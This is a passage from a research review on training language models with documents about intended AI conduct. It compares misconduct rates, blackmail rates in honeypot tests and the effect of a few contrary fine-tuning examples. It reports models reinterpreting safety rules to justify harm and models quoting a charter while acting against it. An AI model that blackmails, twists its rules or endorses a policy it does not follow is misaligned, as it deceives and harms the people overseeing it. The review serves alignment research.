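This is close to what the developer with 200 chat refusals needs, because examples from chat improved behavior in a setting where the model worked alone. Models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to match the results of fine-tuning alone, not counting the 41 million tokens of documents. For Qwen3, the advantage disappeared with the largest sets of examples that included reasoning, because misconduct was near zero with or without the documents.

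Li and colleagues also compared three specifications built on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third, equal in length to the second, split them into many narrower rules. Both longer versions reduced misconduct compared with the rules alone. Explanations were better than narrower rules at preventing the model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with narrower rules and 2% with explanations.

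### Outside tests of the method

Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic and its fellowship program. The company has a stake in showing that its methods work, and outsiders can't repeat the Claude experiments without its base models and training data. Li and colleagues used open models and released some of the versions they trained, so other researchers could check their results.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, retested the released models. They measured misconduct of 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3 after documents and chat examples, close to the original figures. The cheese result was less reliable. To separate the effect of explaining the examples from a general shift in opinion, they calculated

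(effect of the documents with cheese training) − (effect of the documents without it)

A positive number means the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese conversations. Across six models and two values, this number was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases and marginally positive in one. Llama showed the strongest effect for American values and none for affordability.

The method was also sensitive to contrary examples. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the chat examples for Qwen2.5 with responses that violated the specification, misconduct rose from 6% to 31%. Training on the same chat examples without the documents resulted in 65% misconduct, so the documents still reduced it considerably. When 20% of the examples were contrary, misconduct reached 67%, as high as before any of this training.

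A more controlled experiment used an invented job in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The documents described dispatchers who follow a charter with rules about fairness and qualifications. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 assignments in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and the lowest price later pointed to different crews, a model with 110 billion parameters followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that chose the cheaper crew over the charter's choice cut this to 13%.

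The other 8,028 examples fit both rules, so they didn't favor either one. The 164 were the only fine-tuning examples that distinguished between the rules, and the model saw each one only twice. A set smaller than the developer's 200 refusals can therefore have a large effect without much repetition if it distinguishes between rules that both fit the rest of the data. A few mistaken examples could have just as large an effect.

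Describing a rule worked less well than demonstrating it. In another run, the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. The model followed the other two in 53% of cases with training on the documents and 19% without it. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents. This suggests that training on documents only partly teaches conduct that a developer can describe but has never demonstrated.

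### Reciting a constitution and acting on it

Training on documents may teach a model to recite a constitution without acting on it. Claude Opus 4.5 did learn to recite the document about its character. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this risk by comparing many models trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents. Models that remembered more facts about the constitution also answered open-ended questions more in line with it and had lower blackmail rates.

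The correlation is encouraging because memorizing the text could have improved recall without changing conduct. But it doesn't prove that knowing the constitution caused the better behavior. The models with better recall had generally trained on more documents, and the extra documents could have improved recall and conduct separately.

The same models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The researchers take this to mean that the models did not fully connect themselves with the character in the documents. The difference remained after fine-tuning on good examples of the character's behavior, and Claude Opus 4.5 showed it too.

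Other experiments show that a model can describe or endorse desired behavior without reliably showing it. Google DeepMind's early models got better at listing the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. In the crew experiment, the models trained with and without the 164 contrary examples endorsed the charter about equally often when asked about it, but only one of them usually followed it. Baines and colleagues trained another model with reinforcement learning on assignments that fit both rules. In its reasoning, it sometimes quoted phrases from the charter and then picked the cheapest crew. Asking a model about a policy is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it follows the policy when doing so has a disadvantage.

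### Adding documents about AI conduct to pretraining

Developers could also add such documents much earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens of text, roughly 1% of it from documents about AI conduct. In the test, the models chose what an AI assistant would do in a scenario, given a good option and a harmful one. The table shows how often they picked the harmful option before any fine-tuning.

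| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The model improved as much on scenarios the documents didn't cover as on those they did, so it had not simply memorized the right choice for each scenario. But all the questions had the same two-option format, and a model could do well by picking whichever option sounded more virtuous. Models this small can't work as agents, so the test could not measure what they would do with real tools.

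Much of the effect remained after fine-tuning and preference tuning. With a system message asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the rate was 9% with the added documents and 34% without them. Adding 500 million tokens of documents at the end of pretraining worked almost as well as adding ten times as many throughout. Average scores on general ability tests fell by two to four percentage points.

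OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from a larger test. A model about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini trained on 340 million tokens of the same documents, then on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training. Documents about well-behaved AIs still helped a little on multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues. When the model was tested as an agent, average scores were about the same whether it had trained on documents about well-behaved AIs, harmful AIs or neither.

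In chat tests, the model behaved at least as well with either kind of document as without them, and documents about harmful AIs sometimes helped more. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model. The conflict with Anthropic's results may come from the documents' content, since Kutasov and colleagues used text about one assistant's principles and reasons, while OpenAI's documents described many fictional AIs facing a choice. The later reinforcement learning also differed, with Anthropic rewarding harmless behavior and OpenAI rewarding correct answers to reasoning problems.

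### How often the models saw each example

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the repeat count (R). Tice and colleagues call their method upsampling, but they added new documents instead of copying old ones. They generated about 2,800 documents on good conduct for each scenario. Their total token count roughly matches the number of tokens used in training, so the model saw each scenario thousands of times but each document only about once.

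Baines and colleagues repeated their documents, always for four passes. When they increased training from 19 million tokens to a billion, they added documents rather than passes. Kutasov and colleagues report the size of their datasets but not the number of passes. Their improvement from 3% to 1% came from a larger set of honeypots, and they did not test whether extra passes over the smaller set would have done as well.

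The advice dataset would be good for testing repetition directly. One model could train on all 3 million tokens once, and another on a random tenth of the conversations ten times, with the same number of updates. A third could train on ten rewordings of each conversation in that tenth. The tests would need honeypots unlike any in training and checks for lost tool skills and false refusals.
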